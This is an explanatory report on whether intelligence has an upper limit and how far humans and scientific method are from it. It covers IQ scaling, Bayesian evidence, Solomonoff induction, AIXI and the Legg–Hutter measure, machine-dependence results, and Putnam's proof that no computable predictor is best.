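# Is There a Ceiling on Intelligence, and Are Humans or Their Science Near It?

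## What a ceiling on intelligence would mean

A ceiling on intelligence would be a level of intelligence that no person, animal, machine or any other reasoner could exceed. Intelligence has a broad meaning here. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), defines it as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, which covers proving a theorem, finding food and running a laboratory. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance.

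This report examines two claims. The first is that human cognition is not the best possible, so some mind could reason better than any person does. The second is that current scientific method, the shared practice of proposing hypotheses, testing them and checking one another's results, is not the best possible way of finding things out. Either could be true without the other. Scientific method improved when people adopted the randomised trial, though they were no cleverer than their grandparents, and a far better mind might still have to run experiments much as we do.

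The modern debate usually starts from the British mathematician Irving John Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ..." (Good, 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Alan Turing had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good (1962) had also sketched a route from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage of the cost, to the baby Newton and beyond.

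Good defines his machine by comparison with the cleverest human, which leaves open how much more intelligent than Newton a mind could be. His intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast intelligence would grow, which doesn't determine how high it could go. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread Good's argument, drew one growth curve that runs off to infinity after 18 months. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, points out that Bostrom also said real growth would leave that curve as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

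### Four questions

People who argue about a ceiling on intelligence often fail to separate four questions: whether a maximum exists, whether physics allows anything to reach it, how far below it humans are, and whether being closer to it would make much difference.

Intelligence may not have a maximum. Whole numbers don't, since anyone can add one to the largest number named. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence must have a limit because every physical quantity known to science has one, and asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" It is fair to ask for evidence, but we can't tell where a quantity's limit lies just from knowing that it has one. Speed is one of Kelly's own examples of a finite quantity, and light travels more than twenty million times as fast as the fastest sprinter.

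Two board games show how the answers can differ. In tic-tac-toe, players fill a grid of nine squares, and a player who makes no mistakes never loses. Most people learn to play this way as children. There is a maximum level of play and ordinary humans reach it, so there is no headroom. Nothing could play better than a careful ten-year-old, though a cleverer player might set more traps for a careless opponent.

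Chess also has a maximum level of play. The rules end every game after a finite number of moves, so one could in principle work backwards from the final positions and label every position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position labelled as a win for that player. Otherwise it is a draw if some move leads to a draw, and a loss if none does. Perfect play means never moving to a position with a worse label for the player. Chess has more than 10^40 legal positions, so nobody has finished the labelling, and nobody knows whether the opening position is a draw. The ceiling certainly exists, but nobody can show that they have reached it. Humans are some distance below it, because chess programs beat the best of them.

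A third task, calling the toss of a fair coin, has a ceiling of 50 per cent, which everyone reaches by guessing. More intelligence would not help, because the caller has no information to work on. So whether humans are near the ceiling depends on the task, and a task on which they are at the ceiling may be one where intelligence makes no difference.

### Why IQ cannot measure the distance

IQ tests cannot measure how far humans are from a ceiling on intelligence, because IQ scores rank people against other people. Test-makers give a test to a large sample, set the average at 100 and usually allot 15 points to each standard deviation (a standard measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The psychologist Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, stresses that this is very different from measuring length or weight. Zero inches means no length, and 100 inches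 is twice as long as 50. A score of 130 places a person in the top 2 per cent and a score of 100 places a person in the middle, but the first person is not 30 per cent smarter than the second. A rise from 100 to 103 is also not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136.

The size of the population therefore limits how high the scale can meaningfully go. On the usual bell curve, a score of about 195 belongs to one person in eight billion, roughly the number of people alive. A score of 300 would belong to the best of some 10^40 people, more than will ever exist, so it has no meaning. The scale also can't show a change in everyone's ability. If everyone became twice as good at solving problems, the average would return to 100 once the test-makers had drawn a new sample. Average performance has risen over the generations, though by far less, which is one reason why, as Haier notes, the comparison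 groups need periodic updating.

Bostrom made the same point about machines in an example quoted by MIRI. If we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455 (a joke figure), we would have no idea what it could do, because it might only have tricks for answering test questions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the link between test puzzles and wider ability is at best a correlation found in one species.

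The tests are still useful for their original purpose. According to *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, Binet, who devised the first widely used test, knew that his scale did not measure intelligence but thought it was as good as a measure for practical purposes. A school can use a ranking to identify which pupils need help. But measuring how far humans are from a ceiling requires a scale with a real zero and equal units, as well as a figure for the best possible result. Haier says that no such scale of intelligence exists yet. He mentions reaction times in milliseconds as a candidate, which would at least provide proper units, but only for processing speed.

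### Whether "smarter than human" means anything

A more radical objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that could have a ceiling. Kelly compares the idea of a ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which placed fish below reptiles and reptiles below apes. Biologists have abandoned the evolutionary ladder, and he thinks we should abandon the ladder of intelligence too. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. In his view, minds consist of many separate abilities, and the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

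In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) made a narrower version of this objection to Bostrom. He granted that speed, memory and brain size are quantities, but argued that we do not know how any of them relates to intelligence across species, because we have no useful measure of it. Even if Bostrom meant his single number only as a simplification, Davis argued, parts of his argument depend on it and are weaker without it, especially the expectation of a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence.

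Chilson and Schwitzgebel state the objection most precisely. Suppose we list every kind of intellectual task, give each a weight, and add up a mind's results into one score. Someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different score. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose mind A scores 0.9 out of 1 at proofs and 0.2 at finding its way, while mind B scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, B wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If proofs count for three quarters of the total, A wins by about 0.73 to 0.55.

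Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the word "intelligence" from the evaluation of AI systems and measuring breadth of performance directly. They start with a weighted average. If f(t) is a system's result on task t and Q(t) is the weight of that task, the score is the sum of Q(t) × f(t) over all tasks. They also want to know how results decline as tasks get harder, since two systems with the same average may fail on different tasks. The proposal makes the weighting explicit, but someone still has to choose Q. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered a mathematical rule for choosing it, while the AI researcher François Chollet prefers to define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

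Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would endanger everyone, accept most of this. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer with a plain no. They add that animal intelligence is not one quantity either, yet humans outdo chimpanzees by a wide margin, and humans, not chimpanzees, went to the Moon.

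The reply works because the choice of weights can change which mind ranks higher only when each mind is better at something. If A does at least as well as B on every task and better on some, then A comes out at least level under every possible weighting, so nobody needs to agree on one. Humans do not quite match chimpanzees on every task, let alone squirrels. But a weighting that puts a chimpanzee ahead has to ignore almost everything that humans do with their minds, and a human with a notebook can keep track of the acorns too. "Smarter" is therefore clear enough when comparing minds that are far apart, though it is vague between near equals. The objection does rule out calling a machine "twice as intelligent" as a person, as well as any curve of intelligence against time that is meant as more than a sketch. MIRI concedes this and notes that Bostrom himself offered to replace his single number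 with a profile of many abilities.

Kelly also argues that no one mind could outdo humans in every ability, because engineers cannot optimise everything at once and a general-purpose mind will therefore lose to specialists. This holds for designs with the same resources, but not between designs of different sizes or generations. A modern phone does arithmetic faster than a 1970s pocket calculator and does many other things too. Kelly grants that calculators and search engines already exceed us in particular abilities, so humans are not at the maximum in those.

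If intelligence has many dimensions, the ceiling is better pictured as a frontier, the set of possible minds that could not improve at one thing without getting worse at another. The claim that human cognition is not the best possible then doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. It means that humans are inside the frontier, so some possible mind would match them at every intellectual task they care about and beat them at many.

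### Whether being closer to the ceiling would matter

Even if intelligence can rise far above the human level, the extra intelligence might add little power. Davis observes that brains grew much larger and more complex before humans appeared, without any leap in power like the one that came with humans. Bostrom expects a superintelligence (a mind far beyond humans in nearly all intellectual tasks) to compare to us as a human does to a mouse. Davis asks what follows if the right comparison is between an elephant and a mouse. He also doubts the value of speed, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do all the same things if given ten times as long.

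This last point is correct about what a mind can do eventually but misleading about what it can do in a limited time. MIRI calculates that artificial scientists whose only advantage is thinking a million times faster than human ones would get through about 115 years of thought in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. Any statement about a ceiling therefore needs a time limit. In chess, for example, speed can decide a timed game, even though it adds nothing to what a player could eventually find without a clock.

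Research also depends on experiments and equipment that take time, however. Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He says that cells age at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. MIRI also notes that when a discovery needs a huge accelerator, building it may limit progress more than thinking speed does. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. Both camps therefore agree that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about how many of the problems worth solving are held up by them. The proportion surely varies by field, because research on ageing involves years of waiting and mathematics involves very little.

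### Evidence, and how much it can support

To judge whether a scientist or a scientific method could do better, we need a standard for the best possible use of evidence. The usual candidate is Bayesian updating, in which a reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it according to how strongly that hypothesis predicted what happened.

Imagine a box that holds 1,024 ordinary coins and one coin with heads on both sides. You draw a coin without looking at it closely. The odds that you have the two-headed coin are 1 to 1,024. You flip it and it lands heads. The two-headed coin was certain to do that and an ordinary coin had a chance of one half, so the result favours the two-headed coin by a factor of 2. The rule is to multiply:

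new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the coin is two-headed ÷ chance of the result if it is ordinary)

The odds are now 1 to 512. A result that doubles the odds is one bit of evidence, and in general the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor in brackets. Ten heads in a row provide ten bits and bring the odds to even. Thirteen bring them to 8 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 89 per cent. A single tail at any stage reduces the odds to zero.

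The starting odds matter as much as the flips. If you had ruled out two-headed coins at the start, the odds would have been zero, and no run of heads could have changed them. Good was a Bayesian, and according to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from evidence if any turned up.

The coin problem has its own ceiling. Someone who feels sure after five heads has made a mistake, because the odds are still 32 to 1 against. Ten heads provide ten bits of evidence, and no reasoner can do better than even odds from the flips and the contents of the box alone. A person with a pencil can use all of that evidence, so humans have no room to improve on this part of the problem.

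Greater intelligence may still help a lot with choosing experiments and thinking of hypotheses. A cleverer experimenter would stop flipping the coin and turn it over, which would show at once whether it has two heads. Someone who had never thought of a two-headed coin would put a long run of heads down to luck, having no other explanation to consider.

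## The best possible reasoner in theory

Bayesian updating only compares hypotheses that the reasoner has thought of. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff removed this restriction in theory by having the reasoner consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express. His method, Solomonoff induction, is the usual model of an ideal reasoner, one that has unlimited computation and draws the best possible conclusions from its evidence. Marcus Hutter later added actions and goals to create an agent called AIXI. It gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that he and Shane Legg proposed, which makes it the best-known candidate for a theoretical ceiling on intelligence.

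### Solomonoff induction

The task is to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. A computer can store any record of observations as such a string, so the task is broader than it seems.

The first step is to list all possible programs. This requires a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. A program for it is also a string of 0s and 1s. Each program prints a sequence of digits, so each is a hypothesis about the source of the data. The list is infinite and includes a program that prints the digits of pi, programs that simulate the weather, and vast numbers that print nonsense or nothing.

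Each program then gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits. A ten-bit program gets 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight. The weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The weights add up to at most 1 because no program on the list is the beginning of another.

Then discard every program whose output contradicts the data so far, as a single tail ruled out the two-headed coin. Finally, add up the weights of the surviving programs that print 0 next, do the same for those that print 1, and use the two totals as the odds.

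Suppose the data are 010101, and that a 10-bit program repeats 01 for ever while an 18-bit program prints 01 three times and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 256 times the weight. If no other programs fit, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be 99.6 per cent. If the next digit were 1, the first program would be ruled out and all further predictions would come from the second.

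Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), point out that IQ tests reward the same preference for simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. People reject it only because it is needlessly complicated.

Many real sources are partly random. For these, the hypotheses are programs that compute probabilities, and the reasoner adjusts their weights by the multiplication rule from the coin example instead of discarding them. No short program prints a typical long run of coin tosses, but a very short one can state the rule "heads half the time".

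### How much the ideal reasoner gets wrong

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. Theorists call a source of data an environment and write it as μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment's probabilities.

K limits how many times the ideal reasoner can be wrong. Suppose a source has no randomness and its shortest program is 1,000 bits long, and the reasoner always bets on the digit predicted by the programs with more total weight. Each wrong bet eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below the true program's weight of 2^−1,000, so the reasoner can lose at most 1,000 bets, however long the sequence runs.

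For random sources, Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 ÷ 2) × K(μ)

The squared error of a prediction is the square of the gap between the reasoner's probability and the true one. The total adds up these errors over an endless sequence of predictions, and "expected" means averaged over the sequences the source might produce. The factor ln 2 ÷ 2 is about 0.347, so for K = 1,000 bits the expected total is at most about 347. A gap of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total and a gap of 0.1 adds 0.01, so the bound allows about 1,400 gaps of 0.5 or about 35,000 gaps of 0.1.

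Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows where the factor comes from. The true hypothesis starts with a weight of about 2^−1,000, so the weighted mixture of all hypotheses gives any data at least 2^−1,000 times the probability that the truth gives them. Measured as in the coin example, data can therefore favour the truth over the mixture by at most about 1,000 bits. Each prediction on which the two differ uses up some of this allowance on average. A bit is worth ln 2 in natural logarithms, and the squared error of a prediction is at most half the expected evidence in those units. The total expected squared error is therefore at most 1,000 × ln 2 / 2, or about 347, plus a fixed constant because the weight is only approximately 2^−1,000.

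Hutter also compared the number of digits Solomonoff induction gets wrong with the number for an informed predictor, which has the true probabilities from the start. Solomonoff induction starts with no knowledge of the source. If the informed predictor's expected number of errors is a million on a source with K = 1,000, Hutter's formula gives Solomonoff induction at most about 38,000 more (less than 4 per cent), again apart from the constant.

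### AIXI

Solomonoff's reasoner only observes, and Hutter extended the theory to agents whose actions affect what they observe next. In his framework, the agent repeatedly sends an action to the environment and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The programs on the list now take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards, so each program is a hypothesis about how the environment responds and what it rewards.

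Before each action, AIXI updates the weights of all the programs using everything that has happened so far. It then considers every possible plan, including how to react to each possible later observation. For each plan, it calculates the total reward that each program would give and averages these totals using the weights. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest average and repeats the calculation after the next observation.

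*Universal Intelligence* uses a playground slide to show the value of planning. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward immediately. Climbing brings nothing, but sliding down on the next turn brings a much larger reward. An agent that looks only one step ahead will rest forever, while AIXI will climb. AIXI also doesn't need to be told separately to explore. It would turn the suspicious coin over only if it expected the answer to lead to enough reward later.

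### The Legg–Hutter score

*Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent π is a rule that chooses an action given everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ, and it lies between 0 and 1 because Legg and Hutter only admit environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The sign Σ means a sum over all such environments that are computable, meaning that some program can run them. Legg and Hutter weight these different tasks by the factor 2^(−K(μ)), which gives simpler environments more weight. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's score.

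Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low because it can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation would score higher.

AIXI ranks first by construction. An agent's score is the reward it could expect if someone drew its environment at random using those weights, and AIXI chooses every action to maximise that expected reward, so no experiment could show another agent scoring higher. Legg and Hutter openly say that they derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. The result is a theorem, but we can learn something about intelligence from it only if the weights are sensible.

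"Optimal" here means the best weighted average over all environments, so another agent may do better in a particular one. *Universal Intelligence* gives an example. A stranger lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says yes every time. Unknown to the player, the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. AIXI would presumably say yes and die, even though yes was the best choice on the evidence it had.

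### The endpoint of a continuum

The most prominent recent use of this theory is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter. The report treats intelligence as a continuum, measured roughly by the Legg–Hutter score. It defines human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is well above that level and should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the endpoint, which ever more powerful systems could approach without reaching.

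They caution that AIXI is a learning method that starts from nothing, so comparing it with an already trained system would be unfair unless AIXI first received the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, since AIXI's advantage is only guaranteed to appear as the set grows broader. The same caution applies to people, who come to any test with an evolved brain and years of schooling.

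Genewein and colleagues acknowledge several shortcomings of AIXI. It is not computable, and engineers have struggled to turn the theory into practical algorithms. It cannot represent itself as part of the world or represent other agents like itself. An average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for a system that has to work in this one. The choice of universal Turing machine, which theorists often treat as irrelevant, may also matter in practice.

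### A ceiling that nothing can reach

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to know what each program prints to find out which ones the data refute, and some programs run forever without printing another digit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will run forever. K is uncomputable for the same reason, so nobody can calculate a Legg–Hutter score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that it can only be approached in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

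A ceiling on reasoning can be useful even if no reasoner can reach it. No engine reaches the maximum efficiency that thermodynamics allows, but engineers still find it useful to know how far below it they are. The important question is whether a reasoner that closely approximates the ideal performs nearly as well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, but his proof doesn't show how often such failures would matter.

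*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much error a predictor adds by only approximating the ideal one. If the predictor falls short of the ideal by a total of η bits, averaged over all environments with the usual weights, its extra squared error, averaged the same way, is at most a constant times η. A close approximation is therefore nearly as good on average. In a single environment, however, the extra error can be as large as a constant times η × 2^K. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is only 30, η × 2^K is about a million, whereas Solomonoff's bound for the ideal reasoner is about 10.

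This result holds because a predictor can guess blindly after some opening string of digits that the ideal reasoner considers extremely improbable. Doing so barely lowers its average performance, because the string hardly ever occurs. But in an environment that always begins with that string, every blind guess counts. Closeness to the ceiling is therefore meaningful as an average over all environments, but it guarantees very little about performance in any particular complicated world, including ours.

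### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable worlds, and AIXI is not computable, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI. It treats the universe as separate from itself, much as a player treats a video game. Real reasoners are made of the same matter as everything else, and other reasoners make predictions about them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) precisely stated the failures that this mismatch is commonly said to cause and set out to prove that they occur. They focused on a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the data to predict.

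Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, offer the most developed repair. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as everything else. The true universe must be among these hypotheses, which is hard to ensure when it contains other agents of the same kind. If A predicts B while B is predicting A, the calculation may never end. The paper therefore uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. With the oracle, the hypotheses include all computable universes as well as those with other such agents, and the agents' predictions of one another are consistent.

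The repair also changes which action counts as best. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate. Under classical game theory, a player should defect even against an exact copy of itself. The embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it cooperates and scores higher. Philosophers still dispute whether that reasoning is sound, so the ceiling for action is less settled than the ceiling for prediction.

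This work addresses AIXI's isolation from the world, but it still relies on a device that no computer could implement and on weights that depend on the choice of machine.

### Which machine?

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program. A task that takes one line in one programming language can take a page in another. There are infinitely many universal Turing machines, and Solomonoff's theory works with any of them.

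The standard defence is that any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, a fixed program that translates between them. Suppose the interpreter is 10,000 bits long. A source with K = 1,000 on the first machine then has a K of at most 11,000 on the second, and the bound on total squared error rises from about 347 to about 3,800. That is eleven times as large, but still a fixed total for an endless sequence. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says that researchers in the field usually call the choice of machine largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine.

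The defence is good for long sequences but weak for short ones, because the interpreter can be any length and so the bound can be arbitrarily large. A guarantee that starts to matter after forty thousand observations doesn't help a scientist who has forty. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes this point about the theory's optimality results, which are compatible with arbitrarily poor decisions because the error on a given sequence is finite but has no fixed limit.

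The problem is far worse for agents, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They take any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", and construct a hypothetical world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule. Once the agent breaks it, the world gives zero reward forever, a condition they call hell. They then choose a machine on which this world has a very short program, so that the world starts with nearly all the weight.

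An AIXI built on that machine will follow the rule because it expects almost no reward from any other action. As long as it obeys, the normal world and the world with hell in it produce identical observations, so it never gets evidence that it is mistaken. It could tell the two worlds apart only by breaking the rule, which it will do only if it expects almost no reward from obeying. In one example, the rule predicts every third digit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. The AIXI follows it and is right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

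An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on another, and any computable rule of behaviour, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter also examined a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, which only requires an agent to be on the frontier described earlier, with environments in place of tasks. AIXI meets this standard, but so does every other agent, because for each one some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

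Such machines are contrived, but they can be close to ordinary ones by the usual measure. If the agent breaks the rule only when it expects less than 0.01 (out of a maximum of 1) from obeying, the bad machine needs an interpreter of only about seven bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Seven bits would add less than 3 to Solomonoff's bound on prediction error. Changing to the bad machine therefore barely harms a reasoner that only makes predictions, even though it is disastrous for one that has to act.

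### Attempts at a repair

The obvious remedy is to allow only natural machines. *Universal Intelligence* had suggested limiting the complexity of the machine, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and proved that the ranking he wanted doesn't exist. One could instead require a short interpreter to and from some reference machine, but choosing the reference machine raises the same problem.

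Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. Leike and Hutter describe one such agent, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine it starts from. To guarantee this, the agent must take actions that it has good reason to think are disastrous. It can also meet the guarantee by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, because no agent could do better from there. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard and leave open what the right one is.

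A more drastic response is to reject the weighting altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to define it. Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight if the weights are to add up to 1. The weights must therefore shrink along the list of environments, but this does not determine their order. Genewein and colleagues suggest settling the matter by training a predictor on as much interesting real-world data as possible. That is sensible engineering, but it gives up the idea of a ceiling fixed by mathematics alone.

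### Where humans stand on this scale

Nobody has measured a human Legg–Hutter score. *Universal Intelligence*, which discusses the subject in one short paragraph, predicts that people would do well in extremely simple environments. It says their performance in complex ones is hard to guess, since much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses. It also suggests that some learning algorithms might score higher than people.

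If a computer could in principle reproduce human behaviour, the theory implies that humans are below the maximum, because no computable agent attains AIXI's score on any machine. The same is true of every computer that anyone will ever build, and the shortfall may be tiny. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if they only memorise what AIXI would do for a long enough time. The theorem therefore does not show that there is substantial room above humans.

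The size of a gap between two agents' scores would also be hard to interpret. An environment with a K of 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10^−301. If chess were such an environment, the difference between always losing and always winning would first appear around the 301st decimal place. Scientific problems are presumably more complicated than chess, so an agent could far surpass us at any one of them and barely raise its score. An agent could also beat us in very simple environments, where the weight is large, and still be useless in a laboratory. The ranking of agents can also change with the machine. A thermostat would be almost perfectly intelligent on some machine, and so would the average person on another, if human behaviour is computable.

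The bound on prediction is better established. For a reasoner that only observes, Solomonoff induction gives a definite standard for how much anyone could learn from the evidence, given a reasonable machine and plenty of data. Changing the machine shifts this standard by a fixed amount. In principle, one could give people prediction tasks with known sources and compare their errors with the standard, which would measure how much they could improve at each task.

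## Why no computable method is best

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so real reasoners cannot reach that ceiling. There is also no best method among those that a computer can run, because Hilary Putnam proved that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam published the proof in 1963, in "Degree of Confirmation and Inductive Logic", as an attack on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wanted to define a degree of confirmation, a number that fixes how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam reasoned that if there were one correct definition, a machine that followed it would be the cleverest possible learning machine. He required that a program be able to compute the machine's predictions, since otherwise nobody could follow the method. He also required that if the data follow a computable pattern, the machine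 must, from some point on, always give the correct next digit a probability above one half.

No computable predictor does well on every computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can build an endless sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing the digit to which it assigns the lower probability, given the earlier digits, or a 1 if the probabilities are equal. The predictor then never gives the correct digit a probability above one half. The sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and choose each digit by this rule. Another predictor that runs this program gets every digit right.

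Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example of a computable method. If k of the first n digits were 1s, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that the next digit is a 1.

| Digits so far | Rule's probability of a 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

When ones and zeros are level, the tie counts as a wrong prediction of 0, so the next digit is 1. Ones are then ahead, so the rule predicts another 1, but the next digit is 0. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A child would spot the pattern, but the rule counts digits and ignores their order, so it ends up treating the sequence much like tosses of a fair coin.

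Suppose we patch the rule so that whenever the last four digits have alternated, it predicts that they will keep alternating. It now predicts the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... correctly from the fifth digit onwards. But Putnam's construction, applied to the patched rule, gives 1, 0, 1, 0 followed by the block 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 repeated forever, and the patched rule gets every digit wrong. A further patch would fix this but create a new weakness.

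The argument is called diagonal after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of digits. For any list, Cantor constructed a sequence that differs from the first one in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on down the diagonal.

### Whether scientists escape it

Putnam thought that only methods like Carnap's had the defect and that scientists avoid it. He described a method in which people propose hypotheses over time, and the scientist always uses the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the scientist will eventually adopt it and never give it up.

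*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) shows that this comparison is unfair. Putnam's scientist depends on a supply of hypotheses from outside the method. If a program generates the supply, the two together form a computable predictor, which the diagonal argument also defeats. If the supply includes every computable hypothesis, no program can generate it. If Putnam attributed the supply to human creativity, he would have to show that creativity does something no computer could. A Bayesian reasoner given the same hypotheses would do just as well as Putnam's scientist.

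The proof shows that no computable method learns every computable pattern, although some computable method learns each one. Sterkenburg therefore distinguishes a general recipe, such as Bayesian updating, from the specific methods people build with it. The recipe can accommodate any computable hypothesis, but each method must leave some out. If a computer could reproduce human judgement, people too would never learn some computable pattern that another predictor could learn.

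Carnap replied that such failures don't matter. One of Putnam's examples was a law under which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap said that no physicist would seriously consider it. He would consider only laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Putnam had already argued that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law if it were true, so an adequate account of those methods must allow for it. Putnam seems right, since anyone who knows what a prime is could notice the pattern. But Carnap's reply shows that the practical importance of the proof depends on which patterns the world contains.

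Letting a program approximate the predictions instead of computing them exactly doesn't solve the problem either. A program can approximate each weight in Solomonoff induction from below, with estimates that only ever rise towards the true value. But a prediction is one such number divided by another. As both estimates rise, the ratio can go up or down, so nobody knows how close it is to its final value. Sterkenburg uses Putnam's argument to show that the predictions can't be approximated from below, and that moving to still weaker notions of computability doesn't help. In a later chapter, *Solomonoff induction* (2026), he points out that in practice, anyone who uses the approximations has to stop at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, so the diagonal argument applies.

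### Stronger predictors must be more complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg worked out how complex a predictor must be to learn all sequences up to a given complexity. He gave predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. Even a very simple predictor can learn some complicated sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning.

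Learning every sequence up to a given complexity is much harder. The program for Putnam's contrary sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions to reverse its answers. A predictor with a K of 500 bits therefore fails on some sequence with a K of not much more than 500 bits. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a K of up to 10,000 bits must itself have a K of roughly 10,000 bits.

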